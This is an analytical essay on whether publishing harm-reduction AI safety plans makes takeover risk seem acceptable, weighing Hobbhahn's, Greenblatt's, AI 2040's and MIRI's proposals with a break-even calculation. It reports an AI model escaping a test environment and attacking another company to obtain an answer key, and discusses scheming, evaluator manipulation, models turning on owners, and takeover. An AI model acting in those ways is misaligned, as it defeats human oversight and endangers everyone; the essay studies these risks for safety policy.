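# How publishing harm-reduction AI safety plans can shift what risk counts as acceptable

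## What do harm-reduction plans propose, and how much risk do they leave?

A harm-reduction plan is a plan to lower the risk of AI takeover that assumes development of more powerful AI will continue. AI takeover means AI systems gaining lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. The researchers who worry about it expect companies to build superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at practically every intellectual task, before anyone knows how to make it reliably serve human purposes. Some of them write plans to improve the odds of getting through that period safely. Others campaign for a halt, an enforced stop to the development of superintelligent AI, usually by international agreement. Halt advocates object to the plans as well as to the companies, because they fear that when a safety researcher publishes a plan and puts the remaining chance of disaster at 15%, lawmakers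 and executives may come to treat 15% as acceptable.

The danger has small precedents. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, discussed one in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. During a hacking test, an OpenAI model broke out of its closed test environment and attacked a separate company, Hugging Face, apparently to get the answer key. Kokotajlo thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI if companies keep racing as they do now.

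Residual risk is the probability of takeover that remains if a plan is carried out. Risk tolerance is the highest probability of catastrophe that a person or institution would accept. A forecaster can estimate a plan's residual risk at 15% and have a risk tolerance of only 0.15%. Halt advocates worry that publishing a residual risk raises other people's tolerance. This could happen through anchoring, in which people's judgments shift toward a number they saw beforehand, or through a change in the Overton window, the range of policies that someone can propose in public without others dismissing them as extreme. That window can move quickly. Kokotajlo gives the example of the Trump administration, which went from denouncing any licensing of AI to blocking the deployment of a Claude model over fears that users could disable its safeguards.

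The last term, political will, is how much governments and companies are willing to give up to reduce the risk. The published plans differ most on this term.

### Planning for a race that nobody stops

In January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, published *What's the short timeline plan?* The paper is built around an imagined conversation with an AI company that sincerely believes it will have AI as capable as its own top researchers by 2027. The company promises to carry out any plan he gives it, as long as the plan delays it by no more than three months, and he considers what to tell it to do.

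Hobbhahn's other assumptions are just as bleak. He assumes that nobody is willing to stop racing, that governments sign no major treaties, and that the United States and Britain pass no large new laws. He also assumes that safety researchers make no great breakthroughs and have to work with improved versions of their existing tools. He chose these assumptions because he wanted a plan that would still be worth having if they all came true, not because he expected all of them to.

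Under those conditions he set two minimum goals. The company must keep its most capable model secure, so that outsiders can't steal it and it can't copy itself out. And the first AI that greatly speeds up research must not be scheming successfully, meaning pursuing its own aims without getting caught. If both goals are met, the company can use that AI for safety research. Hobbhahn imagined it doing a century of human work in less than a year, and the company using the results to make the next, stronger system trustworthy.

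He sorted the measures into two layers. The first consists mainly of monitoring what models do, containing models that can't be trusted, learning when and why models scheme, and keeping security tight. He thought a plan without these measures would very likely end in catastrophe. The second layer would also reduce the risk substantially, but the first takes priority when time is short. He left out three further layers that a great plan would include. He compared this to asking that a car at least have brakes, before anyone has thought about seat belts or airbags.

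Hobbhahn did not estimate the overall probability of takeover under his plan. He wrote that a better version would spell out how much risk to expect and "what risks we'd be willing to take", so he recognised residual risk and risk tolerance as separate omissions. He also noticed a tension in his assumptions, because a company that refuses to wait more than three months may well refuse the other sacrifices he wanted it to make. He published the plan anyway, partly to push AI companies to release detailed plans of their own that governments and academics could criticise.

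### Five levels of political will

Nine months later, Ryan Greenblatt made political will the main variable in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025). Greenblatt is chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research and had commented on Hobbhahn's draft. He described five situations, from a world that cooperates to a company that hardly tries, and asked how much lead time each would allow, meaning time that developers can spend on safety before competition forces them to move ahead.

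| Plan | Political will | Lead time | Takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years | 7% |
| B | The US government secures time for safety work | 1–3 years | Not given in the abstract |
| C | The leading AI company spends its lead on safety | 2–9 months | Not given in the abstract |
| D | Very little institutional support; a small team inside the company has limited computing power | Not given in the abstract | Not given in the abstract |
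| E | Almost no dedicated effort | Not given in the abstract | 75% |

The post's abstract gives risk figures only for the best and worst situations, with the other plans somewhere in between. One forecaster's risk estimate for one technical problem rises from 7% to 75% as cooperation and time decrease. On these figures, going from the worst situation to the best removes 68 percentage points of risk, so anything that raises or lowers political will could matter a great deal.

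Greenblatt directed most effort to Plans C and D rather than Plan A, because he weighed how likely each situation is as well as how dangerous. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the conditions for Plan A have a 5% chance of arising, and a year of work would lower the risk under that plan by 2 percentage points. That work would lower the overall risk by 0.1 points. If the conditions for Plan D have a 40% chance of arising, and the same year of work would lower the risk there by 5 points, it would lower the overall risk by 2 points, twenty times as much. On this reasoning, the leaders and staff of AI companies matter most, since they decide how to spend a few months or a small budget in the situations that Plans C and D describe. For Plan E, where there is hardly any effort to improve, Greenblatt advised raising political will.

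He therefore emphasizes C and D because he judges that another hour of work helps most there. That doesn't make them good plans, and by his own figures a world that carried out Plan A would be far safer than one near the bottom of the table. However, he calculates this as if the researcher's choice of work had no effect on how likely each situation is. If publishing plans for C and D makes A or a halt less likely, the result changes, and halt advocates emphasize this possibility.

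### A slowdown to 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), at the other end of the scale, is a year-by-year story of what the group thinks governments should do. The group wrote it in response to readers who complained that its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, offered no way out, because it ended either in human extinction or in an irreversible concentration of power. Greenblatt is one of the six named authors of *AI 2040*, according to the EA Forum's *AI 2040 Plan A thread*. When it came out in July, his co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios, for its *First look* (2026), that the aim was to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year".

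In the story, AI dominates the 2028 American presidential election, and the new president strikes a deal with China in 2029. Both countries stop AI development for about six months while they set up ways to check on each other, so that neither has to trust the other, and then let it continue at a controlled pace. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that each country would send inspectors into the other's chip factories and data centres, and that the authors expect to locate about 98.5% of the chips that matter. Companies would have to publish how they train their models. If the deal collapsed, the parties would destroy the computing capacity built since it began, so that a new race would not start from a more dangerous point than the old one.

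By the mid-2030s, the AIs in the story match top human experts at nearly everything. The governments then hold them at that level for several years while huge numbers of them work on safety, and can wait longer if the safety problems remain unsolved. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

The scenario is a slowdown only compared with the race it replaces. The economy eventually doubles every year, and by around 2036 only 8% of Americans still have jobs. It counts as a harm-reduction plan because AI development continues and ends in superintelligence. It also includes two outright pauses, and adopting it today would restrict the industry more than any government has so far.

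The paper also describes four other plans, with lettering similar but not identical to Greenblatt's. In Plan D, the companies race, handing more and more AI research to the AIs themselves. In Plan C, the United States regulates, but only as far as its lead over China allows, which means a delay of a few months. Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese projects to make that lead last longer. Plan S, for "shut it all down", is the closest of the five to what halt advocates want. In the paper's version, people may keep using existing models but nobody may create new ones.

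The AI Futures Project takes Plan S seriously, and told a critic that it "might even be better than Plan A". Its main reason for not recommending the plan is doubt that the shutdown would last. A new president could abandon it, and the race would resume with the safety problem no nearer to a solution. Alexander points to arms control, where the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades before Russia's war in Ukraine undid them, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely survived two years.

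Two further reasons to prefer Plan A to a shutdown concern cheating. First, if about 1.5% of chips escape the inspectors, a secret project could eventually use them to build something dangerous, which the authors estimate would take somewhat more than a decade. Under Plan A the open projects keep advancing and can stay ahead of a secret one, whereas a shutdown would halt them. Second, chips and training methods improve, so a model that needs a giant data centre today may later need only a university's computers, and enforcing a ban would then become much more intrusive. Kokotajlo also argues that AI at the level of human experts could bring enormous benefits while remaining weak enough to control.

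The precedents for the argument from instability are mixed. START and its successor held for longer than Plan A would need to, and for about as long as some supporters of a shutdown hope it would last. Plan A also depends on a deal between rivals, which would have to survive from 2029 to 2040. The argument favors Plan A over Plan S only if such deals tend to last around ten years but not thirty, and if ten years is enough. Kokotajlo is unsure whether it is. He thinks a decade of purely human research would probably fall short, and relies on expert-level AIs to do most of the research.

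His team has also run about a hundred war games, in which players act out the choices of governments and companies. In roughly two of them, governments restricted computing power without much insight into how anyone was using it, and learned little about safety. A new administration then lifted the limits, and the AIs took over. These games show how the collapse could unfold, but they are poor evidence of how often it would, because the outcome depends on what the players and organisers already find plausible.

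Kokotajlo concedes that nobody knows what will be politically possible in a few years, and says he might switch to something like Plan S if he came to believe stable deals could last for decades. His preference for Plan A therefore depends heavily on a political forecast. The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

### Estimates and tolerances

Kokotajlo puts the chance of "total catastrophe" at around 15% even if governments carry out Plan A, though he added that his co-authors had different answers. Greenblatt's estimate for a very similar policy is 7%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Greenblatt was estimating the chance of AI takeover, while Kokotajlo's figure covers total catastrophe of any kind and comes from a conversation that also discussed dictatorship and world war. All such estimates are personal judgments, because there are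 no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate a rate.

Readers can't infer from these estimates how much risk their authors would accept. A surgeon may recommend an operation with a 15% risk of death if the untreated disease kills more than half of those who have it, but she would drop it for a safer one. Kokotajlo reasons in the same way. He likens Plan A to playing Russian roulette with everyone and says he would welcome anything more cautious that worked. The 15% risk seems worth taking to him because his baseline, the situation with which he compares the plan, is a race that he expects humanity to lose more often than not. Compared with a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, the same plan adds the full 15% risk.

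The halt advocates' objection therefore applies to some of these plans more than others. If their objection is that planners take the race for granted and tell companies how to run it a little more safely, it fits Hobbhahn's plan and Greenblatt's Plans C and D, since a company could adopt much of what they contain and still compete at nearly full speed. It fits *AI 2040* poorly, because no company can carry out a treaty between the United States and China, and a lawmaker who used the scenario as the standard would have to demand far more than current law does.

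If the problem is the published risk estimate, the pattern is different. Hobbhahn's plan gives no figure for readers to anchor on, and Greenblatt's 75% for Plan E is more likely to alarm readers than reassure them. The low figures, 7% and 15%, belong to the two plans that require the most from governments, and readers of those plans could conclude that experts had found an acceptable level of risk for going ahead. They could also apply the 15% to a much weaker policy, forgetting that Kokotajlo's estimate assumed a decade of verified restraint.

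## What is the halt advocates' argument, and what must be true for it to succeed?

Halt advocates have made their case against harm-reduction plans in pieces, across research papers, forum posts and arguments on social media. They often had AI companies in mind rather than the people who write plans. Put together, the pieces make an argument with five premises:

1. Harm-reduction plans leave an unacceptable residual risk.
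2. A halt would leave much less.
3. Governments might really agree to a halt, so there is something to lose.
4. When respected safety researchers publish a plan, some people who would otherwise have backed a halt settle for the plan.
5. Losing those people does more harm than the plan does good by winning over people who would otherwise have let companies race.

If all five are true, publishing a plan raises the overall chance of AI takeover. That could happen even if the plan is far better than a race and its author is completely honest about the remaining danger. But someone can accept that plans draw support away from a halt and still want them published, because the plans may draw even more people away from racing.

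### Why halt advocates reject the residual risk

The fullest defence of the claims about risk comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that did technical safety research for most of its history and turned toward policy and public communication in 2023. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI researchers Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, describes four ways the world could respond to advanced AI. Countries could build the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, which the paper calls an off switch, and then use it to impose a halt. The United States could run a national project to reach powerful AI first and control everyone else's. Governments could leave companies mostly alone. Or rival countries could hold each other back by threatening sabotage. The paper rates each path for four dangers, including "bad lock-in", in which the world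 gets stuck with harmful values or an oppressive regime.

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The ratings are the two researchers' own judgments. They found every path except the halt unacceptably dangerous, though they called the halt difficult to implement and "not a complete strategy", and thought it might have to last for decades. *AI 2040*, published a year later, falls between their categories because its plan is to build much of the off switch but use it for temporary pauses.

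In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a halt. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end AI chips, together worth around half a million dollars, outside a monitored facility.

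The halt advocates' moral premise is that a "10% chance of extinction is unacceptable." They support it by pointing to the nuclear industry and other fields, where people take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Together, those ratios make the expected death toll from a 10% chance of extinction more than a hundred million times larger than the one that already prompts strict precautions. Kokotajlo's 15% for Plan A is clearly unacceptable by this standard. Greenblatt's 7% presumably is too, since it is still far higher than any risk a nuclear regulator would permit.

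Neither MIRI paper claims that plans make people more tolerant of risk. Barnett and Scher asked for more plans, writing that the world needs "detailed plans that might actually work". So a person can find a plan's residual risk intolerable and still be glad somebody published it.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for a halt does not exist yet. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Halt advocates therefore need many governments to agree at the same time, and have reason to worry about anything that persuades a few governments to settle for less than a halt.

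### Do people settle for less?

The nearest thing to direct testimony comes from Connor Leahy and Gabe, two campaigners against the AI race, who in 2023 described a pattern they kept seeing in the AI safety community. Someone thinks stopping AI progress would be great, decides it is infeasible, and advocates something weaker. They then keep quiet about their original belief for fear that nobody will listen to the weaker proposal either. Leahy and Gabe told such people that "YOU ARE the Overton window".

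Leahy and Gabe's main example was the safety framework, a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. They wrote that because so many safety researchers had endorsed these frameworks, people kept telling them that they were in a minority and that there was an acceptable way to continue. This is the displacement that halt advocates fear, and Leahy and Gabe say it happened to them. But they gave no names or numbers, and they have a stake in the matter. Their complaint was also about company policies and hidden beliefs, so it doesn't apply to a plan writer who says openly that he would prefer something more cautious.

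One reader argued that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 because it seems more achievable, so long as they don't conceal their preference for $20. This answers the charge of dishonesty but not the charge of displacement, because an honest campaign for $15 could still make $20 less likely. Another reader asked whether most staff at the labs and funders wanted to stop. If they didn't, Leahy and Gabe had mistaken disagreement for cowardice, and no support for a halt had been lost.

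The worry came up again after *AI 2040* appeared, this time about Plan A. A forum post, *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, asked which bills supporters could urge their representatives to back. A commenter replied that Plan A was far more complex than Plan S, the shutdown, and could fail at more points. The momentum of the previous few weeks favored a shutdown, the commenter added, so why not use it for that? Someone else gave the AI Futures Project's answer, that a shutdown wouldn't last, and added that the race afterward could be harder, with a stronger China. That is a reason to think Plan A is the better policy, but it doesn't address why supporters shouldn't use the current momentum for a shutdown.

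### Four ways a plan could make risk look acceptable

Halt advocates rarely explain how a plan would change anyone's mind. At least four mechanisms are possible, and each would leave different evidence.

The simplest mechanism is anchoring on the published number. A senator who has never considered how much takeover risk to accept might read that a leading forecaster recommends a plan with a 15% chance of catastrophe. A bill that leaves a 10% chance would then sound cautious to her. If anchoring is at work, people should accept more risk after reading a plan with a 15% figure than after reading the same plan with a 1% figure, and a plan without a figure should not have this effect. The 15% figure should also make a person who would have accepted 30% stricter. And Greenblatt's 75% should raise people's tolerance more than his 7% does, which is hard to believe.

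Halt advocates publish alarming numbers too, which complicates their argument. Leahy and Gabe wanted leading safety organisations to announce that humanity faces more than a 10% chance of dying unless AI progress stops. Scher and colleagues begin their case with expert estimates of around 10%. They evidently expect such numbers to frighten people. For anchoring to hurt their cause, the same number must affect people differently when it accompanies a recommendation to go ahead.

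A plan can also look good because people compare it with racing instead of with safety. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, made a version of this complaint in April 2026, during an argument about Anthropic. Scott Alexander had given Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, credit for putting the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Bensinger replied that Anthropic was doing great if you were "counting up from 0", since an ordinary company doesn't warn the public about its product unless the law requires it to. But he saw no reason to set the bar at 0, and thought Anthropic fell far short of what a company owes the public when it endangers everyone alive.

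Bensinger saw the same mistake in the early support for OpenAI. Compared with a baseline of zero, OpenAI looked like amazing progress because it was a nonprofit run by people who were vocally alarmed about extinction. He doubted that the people around Open Philanthropy were good at distinguishing "marginally better" than the competition from "good enough to actually succeed".

He was criticizing a company's candor and a funder's choices, which is a related but different claim, but his reasoning easily applies here too. The AI Futures Project subtitled *AI 2040* "The least bad plan we currently know of", which invites readers to compare the plan with its alternatives but gives them no information about whether it is safe enough. If people's judgments depend on the baseline, they should find a plan more acceptable after reading about a race than after reading about a halt or the standards for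 nuclear plants, whether or not anyone gives them a number.

The choice of baseline can also hurt a plan. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a survey of responses to *AI 2040*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses Ramez Naam, who called the scenario "a recipe for authoritarianism". Mowshowitz thought Naam was comparing it with a future in which companies develop AI as fast as they can and nothing goes seriously wrong. Plan A has only downsides compared with that future.

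The options presented alongside a plan might also affect whether its risk seems acceptable. People who are unsure often pick the middle option, so a plan between a race and a shutdown can seem like a sensible compromise whatever its actual risk. Leahy and Gabe had seen this happen with safety frameworks. The research group ARC called its version a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing, and Leahy and Gabe complained that Amodei had presented a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. *AI 2040* presents five plans, and its preferred plan falls somewhere between racing and shutting everything down.

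If the options listed beside Plan A affect how people judge it, support for the plan should be higher when the list includes a shutdown than when Plan A is the strictest option. Halt advocates would then help Plan A by campaigning, because the plan looks moderate next to a shutdown. Keeping quiet would not clearly serve them better, because lawmakers who see a shutdown on the list also learn that serious people are considering one, and some will be reading about the idea for the first time.

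Finally, a plan might suggest that somebody has the problem under control. People who never read it may hear only that the experts have a plan, and relax. Bensinger quotes Greenblatt, a plan writer himself, making this complaint about Anthropic. Greenblatt thought an essay by Amodei implied that the company "has this covered". He does not think it does, and he called it unhealthy for companies to give that impression if they believe the risk would be very high even with them in the lead.

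Some people who promote plans share this worry about their own work. One writer who presented two technical proposals for giving AIs the right goals still put the chance of disaster at roughly half. The writer hesitated to publish because a promising but untested plan gives others an excuse to develop AI at full speed. The writer went ahead partly out of honesty toward other researchers and partly in the hope that cheap, effective safety methods would reduce the need for international agreements that are hard to reach. The writer's hesitation is a concession to the halt advocates, but it concerns technical plans that claim some chance of solving the problem, not published risk figures.

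A timid proposal could reassure people in a similar way. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares of MIRI (2025) discussed SB 1047, a failed California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to demand more. Politicians then talked about AI regulation as though AI were an ordinary young industry. Soares found this natural, because people who really believed everyone was going to die wouldn't ask for annual reports. A friend who had helped to draft the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly milder version might have become law. Soares admitted that the episode was consistent with both views and so didn't show which was right.

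If plans reassure people by suggesting that someone is handling the problem, then learning that a plan exists should make people less worried. Modest plans should do this more than drastic ones, since a call for a treaty between the United States and China does not suggest that the problem is under control. Putting the residual risk on the first page should reduce false reassurance, because it is difficult to read "15% chance of catastrophe" and conclude that the experts have the problem under control. This conflicts with the advice for an author worried about anchoring, who should leave the number out.

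### Could a plan help to bring about a halt?

The halt advocates' argument assumes that a weaker proposal takes support from a stronger one, but it might instead make the stronger one easier to adopt. In 2024, the forum writer tlevin argued in *tlevin's Shortform* that AI policy people think too much about the Overton window and too little about ratchets. On this view, a modest reform is hard to reverse once it passes, and it makes the ideal policy look more reasonable because there is less left to ask for. Radical proposals, by contrast, can make their supporters and their supporters' allies look unreasonable. tlevin had the impression that the effective people in Washington work through small wins, but knew of little systematic evidence either way.

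The ratchet argument applies better to *AI 2040* than to the plans for companies. Plan A and a halt need much of the same machinery, so carrying out Plan A would build most of Barnett and Scher's off switch. Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks even a partial version would help, because verification and transparency would achieve a lot by themselves. But a company that follows Hobbhahn's advice to monitor its models more closely doesn't bring a treaty any closer.

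Soares wants a shutdown and thinks Plan A could lead to one. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, he calls *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a positive future he has ever seen, but he doubts that the plan would work as written. He expects people who study alignment with the help of AIs to converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer would probably be to back off from building superintelligence with anything like current methods, which few would want to hear. But governments that tried Plan A might see warning signs and move to a shutdown instead, which he believes "has a shot", though humanity would have to be especially competent and lucky. Soares is discussing what might happen if governments carried out the plan. He does not say whether publishing it helps or hurts the campaign for a halt today.

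In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander reports that Kokotajlo meant the plan as a minimum standard. When a politician proposes a data-centre ban or a job retraining scheme, voters can ask where it leads and whether the result is as good as Plan A, and demand better if it isn't. This is nearly the reverse of a "good enough" standard, but it gives voters no particular reason to go beyond Plan A, only grounds to reject something weaker.

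Alexander also borrows the economist Milton Friedman's idea that real political change comes in crises and goes to whoever has a plausible plan ready. Scher and colleagues similarly want leaders to have their treaty at hand when a crisis comes, so the two camps are preparing for the same moment. If leaders in a hurry choose one document, the existence of the other could matter a great deal, and it isn't obvious which they would choose.

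*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, a forum essay, makes a more general case for having many overlapping plans, each of which still works if the assumptions behind another turn out to be false. If three plans each have an independent 30% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup>, or about 66%. Halt advocates can accept this arithmetic but dispute that the plans are independent. If publishing the second plan cuts the first one's chance from 30% to 10%, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 56%.

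### Can anyone predict these effects?

In *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window*, David Manheim (2026) thinks most people who try to foresee such effects are fooling themselves. He accepts that the range of respectable opinion exists and moves, but he doubts that anyone can work out in advance how a particular statement will move it. To do so, a writer would need to know which audiences matter, who will pass the message on and in what form, how opponents will use it, and what everyone will infer about the writer's allies. These groups also react to one another.

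His cautionary example is "Defund the Police", a slogan some American activists adopted in 2020 because they thought an extreme demand would make moderate police reform look centrist. Republicans attributed the slogan to Democrats who had never supported it, and it polled badly even among Black voters who favored the underlying policies. He also thinks the AI safety community spent years softening its talk of extinction to sound respectable. When the technology itself suddenly made the public intensely interested, the community's public statements were vaguer than its members' beliefs. He grants that some of the earlier work to build credibility probably helped.

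Manheim's warning counts against the halt advocates' argument, because they predict that publishing a plan will make lawmakers tolerate more risk and so prevent a halt, which is the kind of forecast he distrusts. It counts equally against any plan writer who privately wants a shutdown but recommends less because a shutdown sounds extreme. Kokotajlo disclaims that motive. In a remark to Axios that Mowshowitz repeats, he said it is still good to recommend "what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably won't listen. His team's main argument against a shutdown is a prediction about how long treaties last, which can be wrong without being a message softened for its audience. But Mowshowitz says the team's reasons also include the difficulty of winning support, and on that point Manheim's warning applies to the team too.

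His essay weakens the objection but doesn't refute it, because an effect that nobody can forecast may still be real. He accepts that strategic communication sometimes works when the audience is well defined, the causal chain is short, institutions support it, and feedback comes quickly. Some versions of the halt advocates' claim nearly meet those conditions. For example, a company's safety team might copy a threshold from a published plan and cite the plan when critics complain. The claim that a scenario published in 2026 will change how much risk voters accept in 2029 is far more speculative.

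### The break-even point

We can check the last premise, that the lost chance of a halt outweighs the gain over racing, with arithmetic once we have the numbers. Suppose the world races, carries out the plan, or halts, with takeover risks *R*, *P* and *H* respectively, where *R* > *P* > *H*. Publishing the plan moves probability *a* from racing to the plan and probability *b* from a halt to the plan.

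Everything that moves from racing to the plan lowers the risk by *R* − *P*. Everything that moves from a halt to the plan raises it by *P* − *H*. So the total risk changes by

*b*(*P* − *H*) − *a*(*R* − *P*),

and publication does harm only if

*b*/*a* > (*R* − *P*)/(*P* − *H*).

If the risks are 45% for racing, 20% for the plan and 5% for a halt, the right-hand side is 25/15, or 1.67. Publication then does harm only if it takes more than five points of probability from a halt for every three it takes from racing. A pessimist might put these risks at 95%, 90% and 20%. The right-hand side is then 5/70, or 0.07, and publication does harm if it takes one point from a halt for every thirteen it takes from racing.

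| Assumptions | Racing | Plan | Halt | Publication does harm if *b*/*a* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan removes much of the risk | 45% | 20% | 5% | 1.67 |
| Same race and halt, weaker plan | 45% | 40% | 5% | 0.14 |
| Pessimist | 95% | 90% | 20% | 0.07 |
| Close to Kokotajlo's estimates | 55% | 15% | 5% | 4 |

All of these figures except Kokotajlo's 15% are illustrative. The 55% is a guess at what he meant by "more likely than not" in the 80,000 Hours interview, and the 5% for a halt is invented.

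Suppose everyone agrees that publication moves three points from racing to the plan and one point from a halt to the plan. Total risk then falls by 0.6 percentage points on the assumptions in the table's first row, but rises by 0.55 on the pessimist's. People holding these two sets of assumptions could accept every experiment on anchoring and every opinion poll and still disagree about whether to publish, because one thinks the plan removes more than half the danger of racing and the other thinks it removes almost none. Much of the apparent disagreement about messaging therefore comes from disagreement about how hard it is to align superintelligence.

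The table's second row applies to the plans that assume little political will. If such a plan removes only a little risk, even a small loss of support for a halt outweighs the benefit. Halt advocates therefore have a stronger case against a modest checklist for companies than against *AI 2040*, if both reduce support for a halt equally.

One document probably shifts probabilities by far less than three percentage points, but even tiny shifts would matter. If the shifts were a hundred times smaller, the first set of assumptions would still lower the probability of takeover by 0.006 percentage points. If takeover killed everyone, that would save nearly half a million lives in expectation.

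The risk under a halt depends partly on whether the halt lasts, which is the AI Futures Project's main worry. Suppose a halt that holds carries a 5% risk, and one that collapses puts the world back in a race with a 45% risk. If the chance of collapse is 37.5%, the halt's overall risk is 20%, the same as the plan's. If collapse is more likely than that, moving support from a halt to the plan makes the world safer, and the objection fails however many people switch. On the pessimist's figures, the chance of collapse would have to exceed 93% for the objection to fail. A fair comparison would also assign the plan a higher risk, since Plan A depends on a treaty that could break down too.

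Soares's route from Plan A to a shutdown has the opposite effect for pessimists. If a world that attempts the plan has a 10% chance of switching to a halt in time, the pessimist's risk under the plan falls from 90% to 83%, and the threshold rises from 0.07 to 0.19. Publication might also move some people straight from racing to a halt, for instance by persuading a lawmaker that the danger is real. On the pessimist's figures, each point that moves from racing to a halt lowers the total risk by 0.75 percentage points, while each point that moves from a halt to the plan raises it by 0.7. Since the plan is almost as risky as racing on these figures, a pessimist should mainly ask whether publishing it makes a halt more or less likely overall.

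If a halt has only a 2% chance, publishing a plan can lower that chance by at most two points. With the first set of risks, losing both points would add 0.3 percentage points to the total risk, and the plan would still do more good than harm if it shifted more than 1.2 points of probability away from racing. On the pessimist's figures, it would have to shift 28 points. No published plan is likely to do that, since the AI Futures Project puts the whole chance of Plan A at no more than 20%.

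## Do the authors' caveats prevent a plan from reading as an endorsement?

Plan writers can answer the charge that they make AI takeover risk look acceptable by pointing out that their advice is conditional. This defence is logically sound, because "If the world won't stop, do this" doesn't mean "this risk is fine", any more than telling a drunk friend to at least wear a seat belt means that he is fit to drive.

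How well a caveat works depends partly on who reads it. A safety researcher at an AI company can't stop the company from racing, so advice that takes the race as given is useful to her. Her chief executive has much more choice, and he would hear the same advice as treating his own refusal to slow down as something he can't change. Hobbhahn's three-month limit on delay could sound like that to the company he was addressing.

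An author can correct the impression of endorsement by saying outright that the company should slow down much more, or stop. But this works only if the author remembers to say so and the people who pass the plan on repeat it. Most of the evidence on whether they do is anecdotal, and the best anecdote comes from a plan writer who forgot to include the caveat.

### An author who lost sight of the risk

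In a 2023 talk at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, Buck Shlegeris, who now runs Redwood Research, described his favourite plan for aligning very powerful AI if it arrived soon. He imagined a company called Magma that was close to building such AI. If Magma held back, there was a large risk that somebody else's AI would cause a catastrophe, but if it used its own AI to the full, that AI might carry out a coup. Magma therefore had to compromise by using its AI for urgent jobs such as safety research and computer security while trying to make sure that the AI could be trusted.

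Companies train models by rewarding the answers that evaluators prefer, and Shlegeris saw two ways for this to end in AI takeover. The evaluators might approve answers that were manipulating them, because the model knew things about the consequences that they didn't. Or the model might behave well during training and turn on its owners once it had real power. His plan was to use AIs to help the evaluators, and to stage situations in which a model believes it could do something catastrophic, to see whether it tries. He acknowledged the danger, telling the audience he wasn't sure whether the evaluators' ignorance would be bad enough to get everyone killed, though he had opened by promising them "a good time".

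He published the transcript with a retraction at the front. He stood by the plan as one for dire circumstances, but now thought his attitude to its risks had been "way too blasé". He put the chance of takeover at something like 10–20% if companies followed a plan like his and deployed such AI within ten years, and it seemed "totally unacceptable" to him for companies to impose that risk on the world unilaterally. He wrote that the benefits of AI were enormous, but that getting them a decade sooner didn't justify a massive risk. He wished he had begun by saying "This is not the plan that humanity deserves" and by telling developers in Magma's position to put a lot of effort into finding another way out.

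Shlegeris, who works on takeover risk for a living, gave two causes for losing sight of how terrible a 10–20% risk is. His own estimate used to be much higher, so the new one felt "pretty chill". He also spent a lot of time arguing with people more pessimistic than he was, so he was repeatedly the one saying that a plan was more likely to work than they thought. The lapse was easier because he saw his job as helping developers make the best of whatever situation they were in. He considered keeping the world out of that situation someone else's job, so he often didn't think about whether the situation was acceptable.

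He credited conversations with Greenblatt and Beth Barnes for the correction. Barnes was working on safety standards for AI companies, and a plan like his probably couldn't meet the standards she wanted. He had also become more hopeful that companies could be much more careful than he had assumed. He now suggested that people worried about takeover should perhaps aim for enough coordination to bring the overall risk down to 1%, instead of settling for about 10%. That would mean spreading the automation of research over a decade instead of a year, and having much better arguments that a given AI was safe. He still thought it was worth pushing companies toward a plan at least as good as his own, because he expected them to do something riskier.

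Shlegeris's account gives halt advocates strong support, since he is an expert who lost his sense of proportion while working on a plan and left out a caveat he believed. But the causes he named aren't the ones in their argument. His number felt small because he was comparing it with his own old estimates and those of the pessimists he argued with, not because he had read a respected colleague's 15% and concluded that 15% was normal. Halt advocates publish plenty of high estimates themselves. If Shlegeris is right about his own mind, hearing someone predict a 90% chance of doom could make 15% feel more comfortable than any plan does.

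Shlegeris is also only one person, describing a mistake he recognized. People who drift without noticing don't write retractions, so we can't tell from his case how common the drift is. He was corrected by a colleague whose job is to think about standards, which a senator's aide reading a plan doesn't have. The objection mostly concerns how much risk lawmakers and executives will tolerate, and Shlegeris reported nothing about them. He also didn't report how his audience, who heard the talk without the preface, understood it.

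### Warnings that are easy to leave behind

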